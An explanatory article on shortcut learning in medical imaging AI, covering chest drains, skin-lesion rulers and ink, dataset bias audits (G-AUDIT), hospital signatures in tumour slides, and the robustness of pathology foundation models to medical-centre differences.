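The best result on untreated patients comes from a commercial product, Annalise CXR version 1.2. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations, each labelled by three chest radiologists with access to other scans and reports. For simple pneumothorax, in which the air has not pushed the centre of the chest to one side, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 after all patients with drains were removed,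 which left 65 simple pneumothoraces. Most of the simple cases had a drain, so reliance on drains could have inflated the overall score, but it could not have produced the score for patients without drains.

Seah and colleagues suggest that the product avoided the shortcut because its developers had trained it to recognise 124 separate findings, including drains. This is plausible, but they did not compare the product with an otherwise identical network trained without drain labels. Their only other evidence is that it did slightly worse on patients who were not upright, the one subgroup they tested that had no label in training. That could also be because pneumothoraces are harder to see in those patients. The manufacturer funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training data. A test on drain-free images from another hospital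 would show whether the result holds more widely.

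## Skin cancer, rulers and ink marks

A ruler or an ink mark often appears in a photograph of a mole because a doctor is worried about it, whereas a chest drain appears on an X-ray because a doctor has already treated the patient. Melanomas, the deadliest skin cancers, are usually wider than 6 mm, so a doctor who suspects one may photograph it beside a ruler. If she wants it cut out, she may mark it with violet surgical ink. Doctors are less likely to measure or mark harmless-looking moles, and they never photograph most of them.

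The clinic where an image was taken can also predict the diagnosis. Specialist centres see referred patients, who are more likely to have cancer, and may also own better cameras. In an archive that combines their images with those from ordinary practices, image quality can therefore correlate with malignancy. The ISIC Archive, a public collection used in much of the research on skin cancer classifiers, held more than 23,000 images in 2019, taken at leading clinics in several countries with many kinds of device. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, point out that the mix of diagnoses in such collections matches no real population, because a realistic mix would contain too few melanomas to train on. The strength of the correlation between camera and cancer in the archive then depends on which clinics supplied the extra melanomas.

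### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying lens held to the skin. The investigators photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet ink on the skin, then cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The false alarms below are calculated from the specificities they report.

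| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. The rise in sensitivity came from detecting one more melanoma and could easily be due to chance. A doctor who inks a mole because it looks suspicious and then consults the classifier could count her own suspicion twice, as with the urgent hip X-rays.

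The AUC fell much less than the specificity because every mole in the second set had ink, which raised the scores of melanomas as well as benign moles. The AUC could fall further in a clinic where only some moles have ink, as in the earlier example of a hospital with two scanners.

Comparing marked and unmarked moles from an archive would have been much less convincing. Suppose 60% of the marked moles and 20% of the unmarked ones are melanomas, and a classifier that ignores ink flags 90% of melanomas and 15% of benign moles. It will flag 60% of the marked moles and 30% of the unmarked ones, so ink will appear to double the risk of being flagged. Comparing only benign moles would help, but the benign moles that doctors chose to mark probably looked more suspicious than the rest. Matching, as in the hip fracture study, can balance only the characteristics that somebody recorded.

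In the paired design, each mole is compared with itself, with and without ink. The patient, the diagnosis and the mole's shape and colour are the same in both pictures, whether or not anyone recorded them, so they can't explain a difference in score. Apart from the ink, only the lighting or camera position could differ slightly, and these small differences would have to raise the scores of dozens of benign moles to produce the same result. DeGrave and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped X-ray markers, but they edited a few images digitally, whereas Winkler and colleagues photographed real ink on skin.

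The cropped pictures isolate the effect of the ink less well, because cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the image. They produced fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink, so something else around the moles may have been raising the scores, or the classifier may work better on close views.

The experiment also can't show why the classifier responded to ink. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. The classifier may instead have responded to violet ink as it would to the blue pigment of some melanomas, which could happen even if ink had no link to the diagnosis in training. The team's heatmaps highlighted the ink, which fits both explanations. Their advice to keep ink out of pictures meant for a classifier makes sense under either one.

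Ink matters less when doctors mark both groups equally often. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a classifier that separates melanomas that have grown deeper into the skin from those that have not. The researchers kept images with surgical markings, reasoning that every lesion needed removal and none was benign. They acknowledge that doctors might still have outlined the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas, in which case ink could indicate depth.

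### Classifying a mole that the network cannot see

Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesion in skin images and measured how well a network could still classify them. They used 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, ordinary moles and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths), and trained a separate network for each way of hiding the lesion.

They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle to hide the irregular border. Finally, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299 by 299 picture, which hides the size of most lesions. As a check, they trained a network on entirely black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

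A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUCs from both experiments. The last column is for networks trained on ISIC images with their original backgrounds and tested on the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

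| What the network could see of the lesion | ISIC, original background | ISIC, background erased | Atlas, original background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Outline only | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Nothing, under a rectangle that fits the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Nothing, under a rectangle covering about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

The AUC of 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in an earlier study with the lesions in full view. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, which contained only moles and melanomas, and AUCs vary a lot between such sets. On the Atlas images, a standard seven-point checklist used by dermatologists reached 0.917.

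The network still did surprisingly well without seeing the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues attribute this to patterns introduced when people took and collected the pictures. However, some of the remaining information could be medically relevant, since dermatologists also look for sun damage and other pigmented spots on the surrounding skin. The rectangle also provided some information about the lesion's size and position, since it was larger for the largest lesions and extended beyond the edge of the picture when the lesion was off-centre.

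The column with the erased background helps separate these explanations. With the lesion covered and the background identical in every picture, only the size and position of the rectangle could differ, and the classifier reached an AUC of 0.598. Restoring the background raised this to 0.711, so just over half of the performance above chance came from the area around the lesion. The experiment can't show how much of that came from the skin and how much from cameras, rulers or ink.

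The masked results also cannot show that an ordinary skin cancer classifier relies on the background, because the masked networks had nothing else to use. The network that saw the whole lesion lost 0.048 when the background was erased, so the background helped, but much less than the masked results might suggest. With 70% of the picture hidden, the masked networks did about as well on the Atlas as on ISIC, so whatever they used was present in both collections. An external test on the Atlas would not have exposed it.

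### Rulers and ink explain only part of it

In the follow-up study, the researchers also searched the ISIC and Atlas images by hand for the cues themselves and recorded seven artefacts: dark corners left by the lens, hair, the edges of the gel used with the lens, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. Networks could easily detect them. In ISIC images, the AUC was 0.982 for rulers and 0.978 for ink, and it was still 0.881 and 0.814 when a black box hid 90% of the picture.

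But none of the seven artefacts was strongly correlated with malignancy. A network might combine several weak cues into a useful one. Bissoto and colleagues think the main cues are more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that networks can detect but people can't.

They also built training and test sets in which the artefacts were strongly linked to the diagnosis, but in opposite directions in the two sets. Networks did very well in training but poorly on the test images, where a small network scored 0.447, slightly worse than chance. A method that penalises a network for encoding the artefacts raised this only to 0.514. Networks will therefore use such artefacts when the link to the diagnosis is strong, but in the original ISIC images it was not strong.

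This doesn't contradict Winkler and colleagues' result. They tested a commercial classifier trained on a different and much larger set of images, in which ink may have been more closely linked to melanoma.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) examined HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images from two sites, keeping 7,387 after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion. It too found that rulers and ink were a smaller concern than another cue, the source of the image. The source was both easier to detect and more closely linked to malignancy, so removing every ruler would still have left the stronger cue in place.

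### Scoring a dataset before training a classifier

Pavlak and colleagues reached this result by scoring the dataset, without first training a classifier to diagnose cancer. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues extended the method to text and tables and named it G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). The researchers work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration.

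The audit gives two scores to each attribute recorded with the data, such as the clinic, the year or the patient's age. Utility measures how well the attribute predicts the diagnosis, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. These scores correspond to the first two of the four conditions for harm.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the diagnosis Y:

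utility = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the diagnosis, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If p(y) is the share of images with diagnosis y, then H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 1 bit when half the lesions are malignant. The audit rescales the result so that a perfect match scores 1. It also corrects for chance, because an attribute with many possible values will partly match the diagnosis by luck.

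An attribute with a small utility can still help predict the diagnosis. Suppose half the lesions in an archive are malignant, and rulers appear in 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones. Knowing whether an image contains a ruler reduces the uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1 bit to about 0.95, a utility of only about 0.05. Yet ranking the images by the ruler alone gives an AUC of 0.63.

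To measure detectability, the auditors train networks to predict the attribute:

1. They divide the dataset into several parts and set one aside.
2. They train a network on the other parts to predict the attribute from the image.
3. They record its predictions for the part they set aside, then repeat the process until every image has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.
4. They calculate MI(A;Â), the mutual information between the true attribute A and the predicted attribute Â, again rescaled and corrected for chance.

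Attributes that score high on both measures are the first to investigate.

Skin cancer affects the image, so if rulers are more common beside melanomas, a network might predict a ruler by recognising the melanoma, even if it can't see the ruler. The auditors therefore train separate networks on benign and malignant images, so that the diagnosis can't help predict the ruler. Pavlak and colleagues had shown the problem with an invented attribute that was correlated with malignancy but left no trace in the images. Networks still predicted it better than chance, but this advantage disappeared once the calculation accounted for the diagnosis.

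The correction would be a mistake when the input determines the label. For example, even if injury and disease are unrelated in patients overall, looking only at patients who died would create a link between them, because those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease. In such cases, G-AUDIT trains the networks on all the data together.

### What the audit found in images, text and tables

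Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, leaving out those with missing attributes. They grouped the diagnoses as benign or malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
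| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original height and width of the image were the most concerning attributes. The researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, so the networks couldn't read the original size directly. The networks probably detected traces of the camera or clinic, and year, height and width can all be proxies for these. The three high scores may therefore reflect one problem, and they support Bissoto and colleagues' suspicion that the important differences are in the equipment.

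To estimate how much accuracy could be lost at a given utility, the auditors add an artificial mark to the images, one that any network can easily detect. The mark initially matches the diagnosis perfectly, and they lower its utility by reversing it in some images. They then train a classifier on these images and test it twice, once with the link intact and once with the mark always indicating the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility equaled that of year, height or width, the AUC was about 0.2 lower in the second test.

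This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. A new clinic's cameras are unlikely to be associated with the wrong diagnosis for every patient, and real traces are harder to detect than the artificial mark. Even so, the estimate shows that a utility of 0.05 is not reassuring.

For text, the researchers used 5,201 short passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins. Each passage surrounded a word such as "claims" or "refused", and the task was to recognise language that stigmatised the patient. For two of the three types of stigmatising language, medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A classifier that relied on specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, since all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. It was unclear whether the text should count as a cause or an effect of the label,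 so the researchers calculated detectability both ways and found only small differences.

The tables came from 34,386 intensive care records used to predict death. Missing measurements, such as a missing temperature, were among the easiest attributes to detect, and they appear in the table as a placeholder value. Ventilator use and several drugs that raise blood pressure were also easy to detect. For some attributes, the worst-case loss was again as much as 0.2.

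The audit can't determine whether relying on an attribute like ventilator use is a mistake, so someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the scores. A patient on a ventilator is often gravely ill, so ventilator use may be a sensible predictor of death. But it is also a treatment decision, and another hospital might make it differently.

### What the audit can miss

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody has recorded. The NIH collection didn't record chest drains, so the audit could have found them only after someone had labelled them, although Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have detected them automatically, before anyone trained a model. G-AUDIT could not rank rulers or ink in ISIC 2019 because they were not among the attributes it examined. Because it scores attributes one at a time, it can also miss several weak cues that together predict the diagnosis well.

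Detectability becomes meaningless when an attribute matches the diagnosis perfectly, as the source did in many early COVID-19 datasets. All the images with the disease then come from one source, so a network trained only on those images has no sources to tell apart. Pavlak and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their experiments, where detectability fell as utility rose. In such cases, the developer should treat high utility alone as a warning.

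A high score on both measures shows only that a network could use the attribute. Drenkow and colleagues also trained a network to diagnose skin cancer and could recover the year almost perfectly from its internal features, but this doesn't show that the network used the year to make its diagnoses. Winkler and colleagues' design would provide better evidence. If a clinic photographed the same moles with two cameras, any consistent difference in the classifier's scores would have to come from the cameras or the way staff used them.

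## Tumour slides and the laboratories that prepared them

A photograph of a mole may contain a ruler, ink or traces of the camera. A slide of tumour tissue goes through many more steps before it becomes a digital image, and every laboratory carries them out a little differently. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, are used to these differences, but a network can use them as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

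The laboratory first preserves the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax. Each method leaves its own flaws in the tissue. A technician then cuts a thin slice and stains it with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the recipe and on how long the slice spends in each stain. Finally, a scanner produces the digital image, which varies with the scanner's calibration, resolution and compression. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "site-specific signature" for the combined traces of these steps, together with any real differences between the tumours that different hospitals treat.

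### Recognising the hospital

Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images with clinical and genetic data. Researchers have used it to train networks that predict a tumour's mutations or the patient's survival from the slide alone. In several studies, they tested the networks only on other TCGA slides, many of which came from the same hospitals as the training slides.

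Among patients with breast cancer, age, ancestry, hormone receptor status, mutations in the gene TP53 and the course of the disease all varied significantly between these sites. Only two sites, ILSBio and Christiana Healthcare, had a majority of patients whose cancer progressed within three years. A network that recognised slides from those two sites could therefore predict a poor outcome without detecting any sign of it in the tumour.

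To test whether networks could identify the site a slide came from, Howard and colleagues trained one for each of six cancers, using slides from more than 3,000 patients in total. For each cancer, they calculated the AUC for ranking each site's slides above those from other sites, then averaged across sites. The average ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the slides averaged only 0.623. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the signature, although tumours might also differ in unrecorded ways.

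Developers usually address staining differences with stain normalisation, which shifts the colours of every image towards a common standard. They also use colour augmentation, which changes the colours at random during training so that the network relies on them less. Normalisation made the sites somewhat harder to recognise, but the average AUC for recognising them stayed above 0.85 in all six cancers with every version the researchers tried, including converting the slides to greyscale.

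Texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring pixels varies together, may explain why. The researchers measured both colour and texture in each slide. In breast cancer, normalisation reduced some of the colour differences between sites but had little effect on texture, which still differed more than any of the colour measures. Equalising texture too might hide the site better, but it would probably also remove some of the evidence a classifier needs, because texture reflects the biology of the tumour.

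### Staining and biology at one hospital

To separate staining from differences between patients, Howard and colleagues ran a simulation using breast cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh alone. This minimized differences in preparation, so the researchers could add their own. They took 69 patients, treated 23 as though they came from another site, and trained a network to identify those 23.

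The other 46 tumours all had the oestrogen receptor, a protein whose absence tends to be visible in the tissue. Among the 23, the researchers varied the share of tumours without the receptor from none to all. They also varied, from none to all, the share of the 23 slides whose hue, saturation and brightness they raised by up to 5%.

When no slides had altered colours, the network recognised the group better as more of the group's tumours lacked the receptor. The receptor mattered much less as more of the group's slides had altered colours. With all 23 slides altered, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective normalisation, conversion to grey, lowered it only to 0.934.

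These figures are similar to those for real sites. Howard and colleagues take this as evidence that networks recognise sites mainly by how the slides were prepared and digitised, with staining as a leading cause. The simulation shows that a slight change of colour can outweigh a visible biological difference. It is weaker evidence of how much staining contributes to the signature of real sites, because it did not vary the scanner, the image compression or the way the tissue was preserved.

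### Keeping each hospital in one fold

A classifier might not use a signature that it could detect. To find out how much the signature contributed to predictions, Howard and colleagues compared two versions of cross-validation. In the ordinary version, researchers divide the patients into three equal groups, called folds. They train a network on two folds and test it on the third, repeat this so that each fold is tested once, and average the results. Patients from a large site end up in all three folds, so recognising that site can improve the network's test results.

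In preserved-site cross-validation, all the patients from one site go into the same fold, so the network never trains and tests on the same site. This makes it harder to keep the folds balanced. If one site has most of the patients with a mutation, for instance, the fold containing that site will have too many of them. The researchers therefore had a program search for the assignment of sites to folds that minimises

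error = Σ_f Σ_c [ Σ_s m(s,c) · n(s,f) − (1/k) · Σ_s n(s,f) ]²

Here m(s,c) is 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise, n(s,f) is the number of patients at site s in category f, such as "has the mutation", and k is the number of folds. Each site must go into exactly one fold. The term after the minus sign is the number of patients in category f that each fold would contain if the division were perfect.

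Suppose four sites send 40 patients each, of whom 30, 10, 20 and 20 have a mutation, and the researcher wants two folds. Each fold should contain 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without it. Putting the sites with 30 and 10 together achieves this, so the error is 0. Pairing the site that has 30 with one that has 20 would put 50 patients with the mutation in one fold and 30 in the other. All four counts would then be off by 10, for an error of 4 × 10² = 400.

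The program found perfect balance for 32 of the 58 features that Howard and colleagues tried to predict. For seven features, all in colorectal cancer, at least one fold had more than ten patients too many or too few in a category.

Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. In ordinary cross-validation, networks had appeared able to predict 56 of the features. The AUC fell for 51 of these, and for 20 it was no longer significantly better than chance. The table gives some of the larger losses and one feature that remained predictable.

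| Feature | Cancer | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, each site in one fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion | Lung, squamous cell | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Progression within three years | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

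Accuracy at unfamiliar sites fell least for features that pathologists can see in the tissue. Networks predicted the grade of head and neck tumours (how abnormal the cells look) as well at these sites as at familiar ones, and were only slightly less accurate at distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer. Some mutations also remained predictable, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer.

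Holding out a site breaks any link between the site and the feature, but it also means testing the network on slides with unfamiliar staining, so either could explain the losses. If unfamiliar staining were the main cause, predictions of grade and tumour type should have suffered too, but they stayed stable. This suggests that the larger losses came mostly from breaking the link between site and feature.

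The 20 features may still be detectable in the tissue despite this result. Some of the genetic changes were rare, so their AUCs are imprecise, which may be why several fell below 0.5. Howard and colleagues also warn that the method can discard a real association if it exists at only one site.

They tested reliance on the site more directly with breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained in the ordinary way wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago patients more often than networks that had never seen Chicago slides. This would be expected if the ordinarily trained networks had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry. The test covered only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

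Stain normalisation still helped. With Macenko normalisation, a common version, 17.5% of the predictable features became undetectable at unfamiliar sites, compared with 36% without it. Developers therefore have reason both to normalise slides and to keep all slides from a site in the same fold when testing.

### Foundation models and the hospital signature

A network trained to classify cancers can also learn to tell hospitals apart. Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, examined 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions, 57 of which had sent slides of only one type of cancer. They compared DenseNet, trained on everyday photographs, with KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained on TCGA slides to distinguish types of cancer. A small additional network tried to identify the institution from the features each network computed. Among the 24 largest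 contributors, its accuracy was 70% with DenseNet's features and 86% with KimiaNet's.

KimiaNet's features also did better within every type of cancer, so the advantage did not come only from recognising the cancer and guessing which institution had sent the slide. Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet had used the institution to classify cancers. That is plausible given how unevenly the cancers were distributed among institutions, but a network trained on tissue may also describe every aspect of a slide in more detail, including aspects it does not use to classify cancers.

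Foundation models for pathology are trained on much larger collections, in some cases more than a million slides. They divide each slide into small square patches and compute features for each one separately. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites several studies in which these features reflected the medical centre and scanner more prominently than the biology, despite the greater variety of the training data.

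De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) made one of the early measurements in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five contributing centres, and classified each patch by the labels of the patches most similar to it. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that misled the classifier should have come from the same centre as the patch itself. For the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is better evidence than a test of whether the centre can be recognised, because it connects the centre to errors.

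In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended this approach with PathoROB, a public benchmark. They tested 20 models on 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue, from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the centre could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026.

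### Counting neighbours

PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, compares each patch with the patches whose features are most similar. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out how it works. Neighbours that match the patch in both diagnosis and centre do not count, because either could explain the similarity. Neighbours that match in neither do not count either. That leaves two informative kinds:

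- SO neighbours have the same diagnosis but come from another centre.
- OS neighbours have another diagnosis but come from the same centre.

The index adds up both kinds over all patches and takes the share that are SO:

robustness index = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS)

An index of 1 means the informative neighbours always share the diagnosis, and 0 means they always share the centre. At 0.5, the two are equally common. The index excludes neighbours from the same slide because they would look alike anyway.

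Take a single tumour patch with ten neighbours:

| | Same centre | Another centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 6 | 1 |
| Normal tissue | 3 | 0 |

The patch has one SO neighbour and three OS neighbours, so on its own it would give an index of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A classifier that took a vote of all ten neighbours would still get the diagnosis right, by seven to three. But if the six tumour patches from the same centre were missing from the training data, the vote of the remaining neighbours would be three to one for normal tissue.

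The 2025 paper by de Jong and colleagues introduced an index of the same name on a different scale. That index was the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis divided by the number from the same centre, with neighbours that match in both counted in each number. For the patch above, this gives 7/9, or 0.78. The old index could exceed 1. A value of 1 meant that diagnosis and centre were equally influential, which corresponds to 0.5 on the new scale.

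Readers can easily misinterpret scores if they confuse the two indices. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 on the old index, which means that the centre dominated the diagnosis, but the same score on the new index would mean the opposite. Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models in the 2025 paper to score above 1, at 1.2. It scored 0.771 on PathoROB's patches of four cancer types from TCGA, but the lower number does not mean that the model became less robust.

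The choice of patches also matters. UNI2-h scored 0.93 on the old index, where the centre had slightly more influence than the diagnosis, but 0.711 on those PathoROB patches, where the diagnosis had clearly more. The change of formula can't explain this reversal, because for any one set of neighbours the same influence is stronger under both formulas. The benchmarks differed in their images, the number of neighbours and how they treated patches from the same slide.

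### Measuring distance instead

Grisi and colleagues have three objections to PathoROB's index. The index counts neighbours regardless of how close they are. It also gives one figure for the whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches that the model handles badly. And if none of a patch's neighbours is informative, the index leaves that patch out, so it may score different models on different patches.

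The last problem was severe on Camelyon, which has 20,400 lymph node patches from two Dutch centres. Only 10% to 46% of the patches counted, depending on the model. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours that best predicts the diagnosis. Here that was 11, and most of those 11 had the same diagnosis and came from the same centre as the patch itself. The first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest. On PathoROB's other two main datasets, where it used more neighbours, between 67% and 100% of patches counted.

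Grisi and colleagues propose a measure called CRoMa, the cross-confounder robustness margin. For each patch, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and calculates the average distance to each group:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If the SO neighbours are at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS neighbours at 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means that tissue with the same diagnosis from elsewhere is closer than tissue with another diagnosis from the same centre, while a negative margin means that the centre affects the distances more than the diagnosis does. Doubling all the distances leaves the margin unchanged, so it can be compared between models whose features are scaled differently.

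The table gives results for six of the 20 models on Camelyon.

| Model | Robustness index | Patches the index counts | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin | Accuracy, tumour or normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | 98% |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | 99% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | 97% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | 98% |
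| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | 95% |
| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | 97% |

CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median margin, but CONCH had many more patches on which the centre was at least as influential as the diagnosis. All 20 models had some patches that the centre dominated. This was also true on the other two datasets, where the median margins were generally higher.

A simple vote among neighbours identified the centre with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The last column shows that the diagnosis was also easy to recover, even with Hibou-L, whose features placed almost every patch closer to patches with the wrong diagnosis from its own centre than to patches with the right diagnosis from the other centre. Both centres supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so each patch had plenty of neighbours with the same centre and diagnosis, and an ordinary accuracy test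 on such data would not reveal the risk.

The new margin makes little difference when choosing between models. Its ranking of the 20 models was almost the same as that of PathoROB's index (a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, where 1 means identical rankings), and both rankings largely reflected how easily the centre could be recognised. Its main advantage is that a developer can look up which patches have negative margins and check, for example, whether they come from one type of tumour. Someone still has to record the centre first, and differences between centres may combine the effects of the scanner, the staining and the patients.

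### Tying the centre to the diagnosis

The index and the margin describe a model's features but don't measure how a classifier will use them. PathoROB therefore includes an experiment that gradually links the centre to the diagnosis in the training data, which Grisi and colleagues repeated. The experiment keeps the number of patches, the share from each centre and the share with each diagnosis constant, and changes only how centres and diagnoses are combined.

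Suppose two centres each supply half of the patches, and half of all patches show tumour. At first, half of each centre's patches show tumour. In a later step, the share might be 80% at one centre and 20% at the other. In the last step, one centre supplies all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones, a complete split like that in many early COVID-19 datasets. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0, 0.6 and 1 in these three cases. At each step, the researchers fit a simple classifier to the foundation model's features and test it on data where centre and diagnosis are unrelated.

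BIFOLD reports that, in one of PathoROB's examples, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

PathoROB expresses the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. Grisi and colleagues point out that this can be misleading. If guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, a classifier that falls from 0.60 to 0.50 has become useless. One that falls from 0.95 to 0.79 loses about the same percentage of its original accuracy but keeps roughly two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. They therefore measure the share of this advantage that the classifier loses, averaged over all strengths of the link.

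Models with higher margins lost less performance. On test patches from the same centres, the rank correlation between margin and performance was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on each of the other two datasets. PathoROB's index predicted the losses about as well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.92. The relationship was weaker on patches from other centres, which makes sense because performance there also depends on how well the classifier works on unfamiliar slides.

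The researchers also tested four models that summarise whole slides, using prostate biopsies from two centres. On average over the experiment, classifiers built on MOOZY lost 6.5% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. Choosing a different foundation model can therefore considerably reduce the harm from badly collected data, but results from only four models are weak evidence about which measure best predicts that harm.

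### Correcting the features and retraining the model

Developers who want to keep a particular foundation model can try to remove information about the medical centre from the features it produces. Kömen and colleagues found that such corrections, and the use of more robust models, considerably reduced the risk of serious errors but did not eliminate it.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, instead gave ten foundation models further training, without diagnostic labels, to make their features less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index, on the newer scale, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63. On Camelyon, Phikon scored 0.24 and remained heavily influenced by the centre.

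Their analysis of Phikon-v2 also shows that the scanner can matter a great deal. Before the extra training, a program that grouped Camelyon patches by their features separated them partly by centre and not at all by diagnosis. Patches from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while those from each of the other two centres, which used different scanners, formed their own. After the training, patches from all five centres were mixed together and the groups largely matched the diagnosis. None of these centres had supplied images for the extra training, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar laboratories.

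Removing information about the laboratory does not seem, on the whole, to have removed information about the tumour. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The paper's abstract reports a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure refers to the models' places in a ranking of 20, where a small gain in accuracy can move a model up several places.

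Filiot and colleagues also examined why correcting a model's features after it has computed them might not be enough. They used collections in which several scanners had digitised the same tissue, so any consistent difference between two images of that tissue had to come from how they were made, as with the moles photographed with and without ink. In a simplified picture of one model's features, changing the scanner seemed to shift all patches in roughly the same direction, so subtracting the shift should have solved the problem.

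In a harder test, the model had to find the same piece of tissue among images from other scanners, with very similar neighbouring pieces included as decoys. The extra training raised its score from 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1, and the retrained network reached a given score about eight layers earlier. Filiot and colleagues infer that the improvement requires changes deep inside the network. A direct comparison with the best feature corrections on the same task would be stronger evidence.

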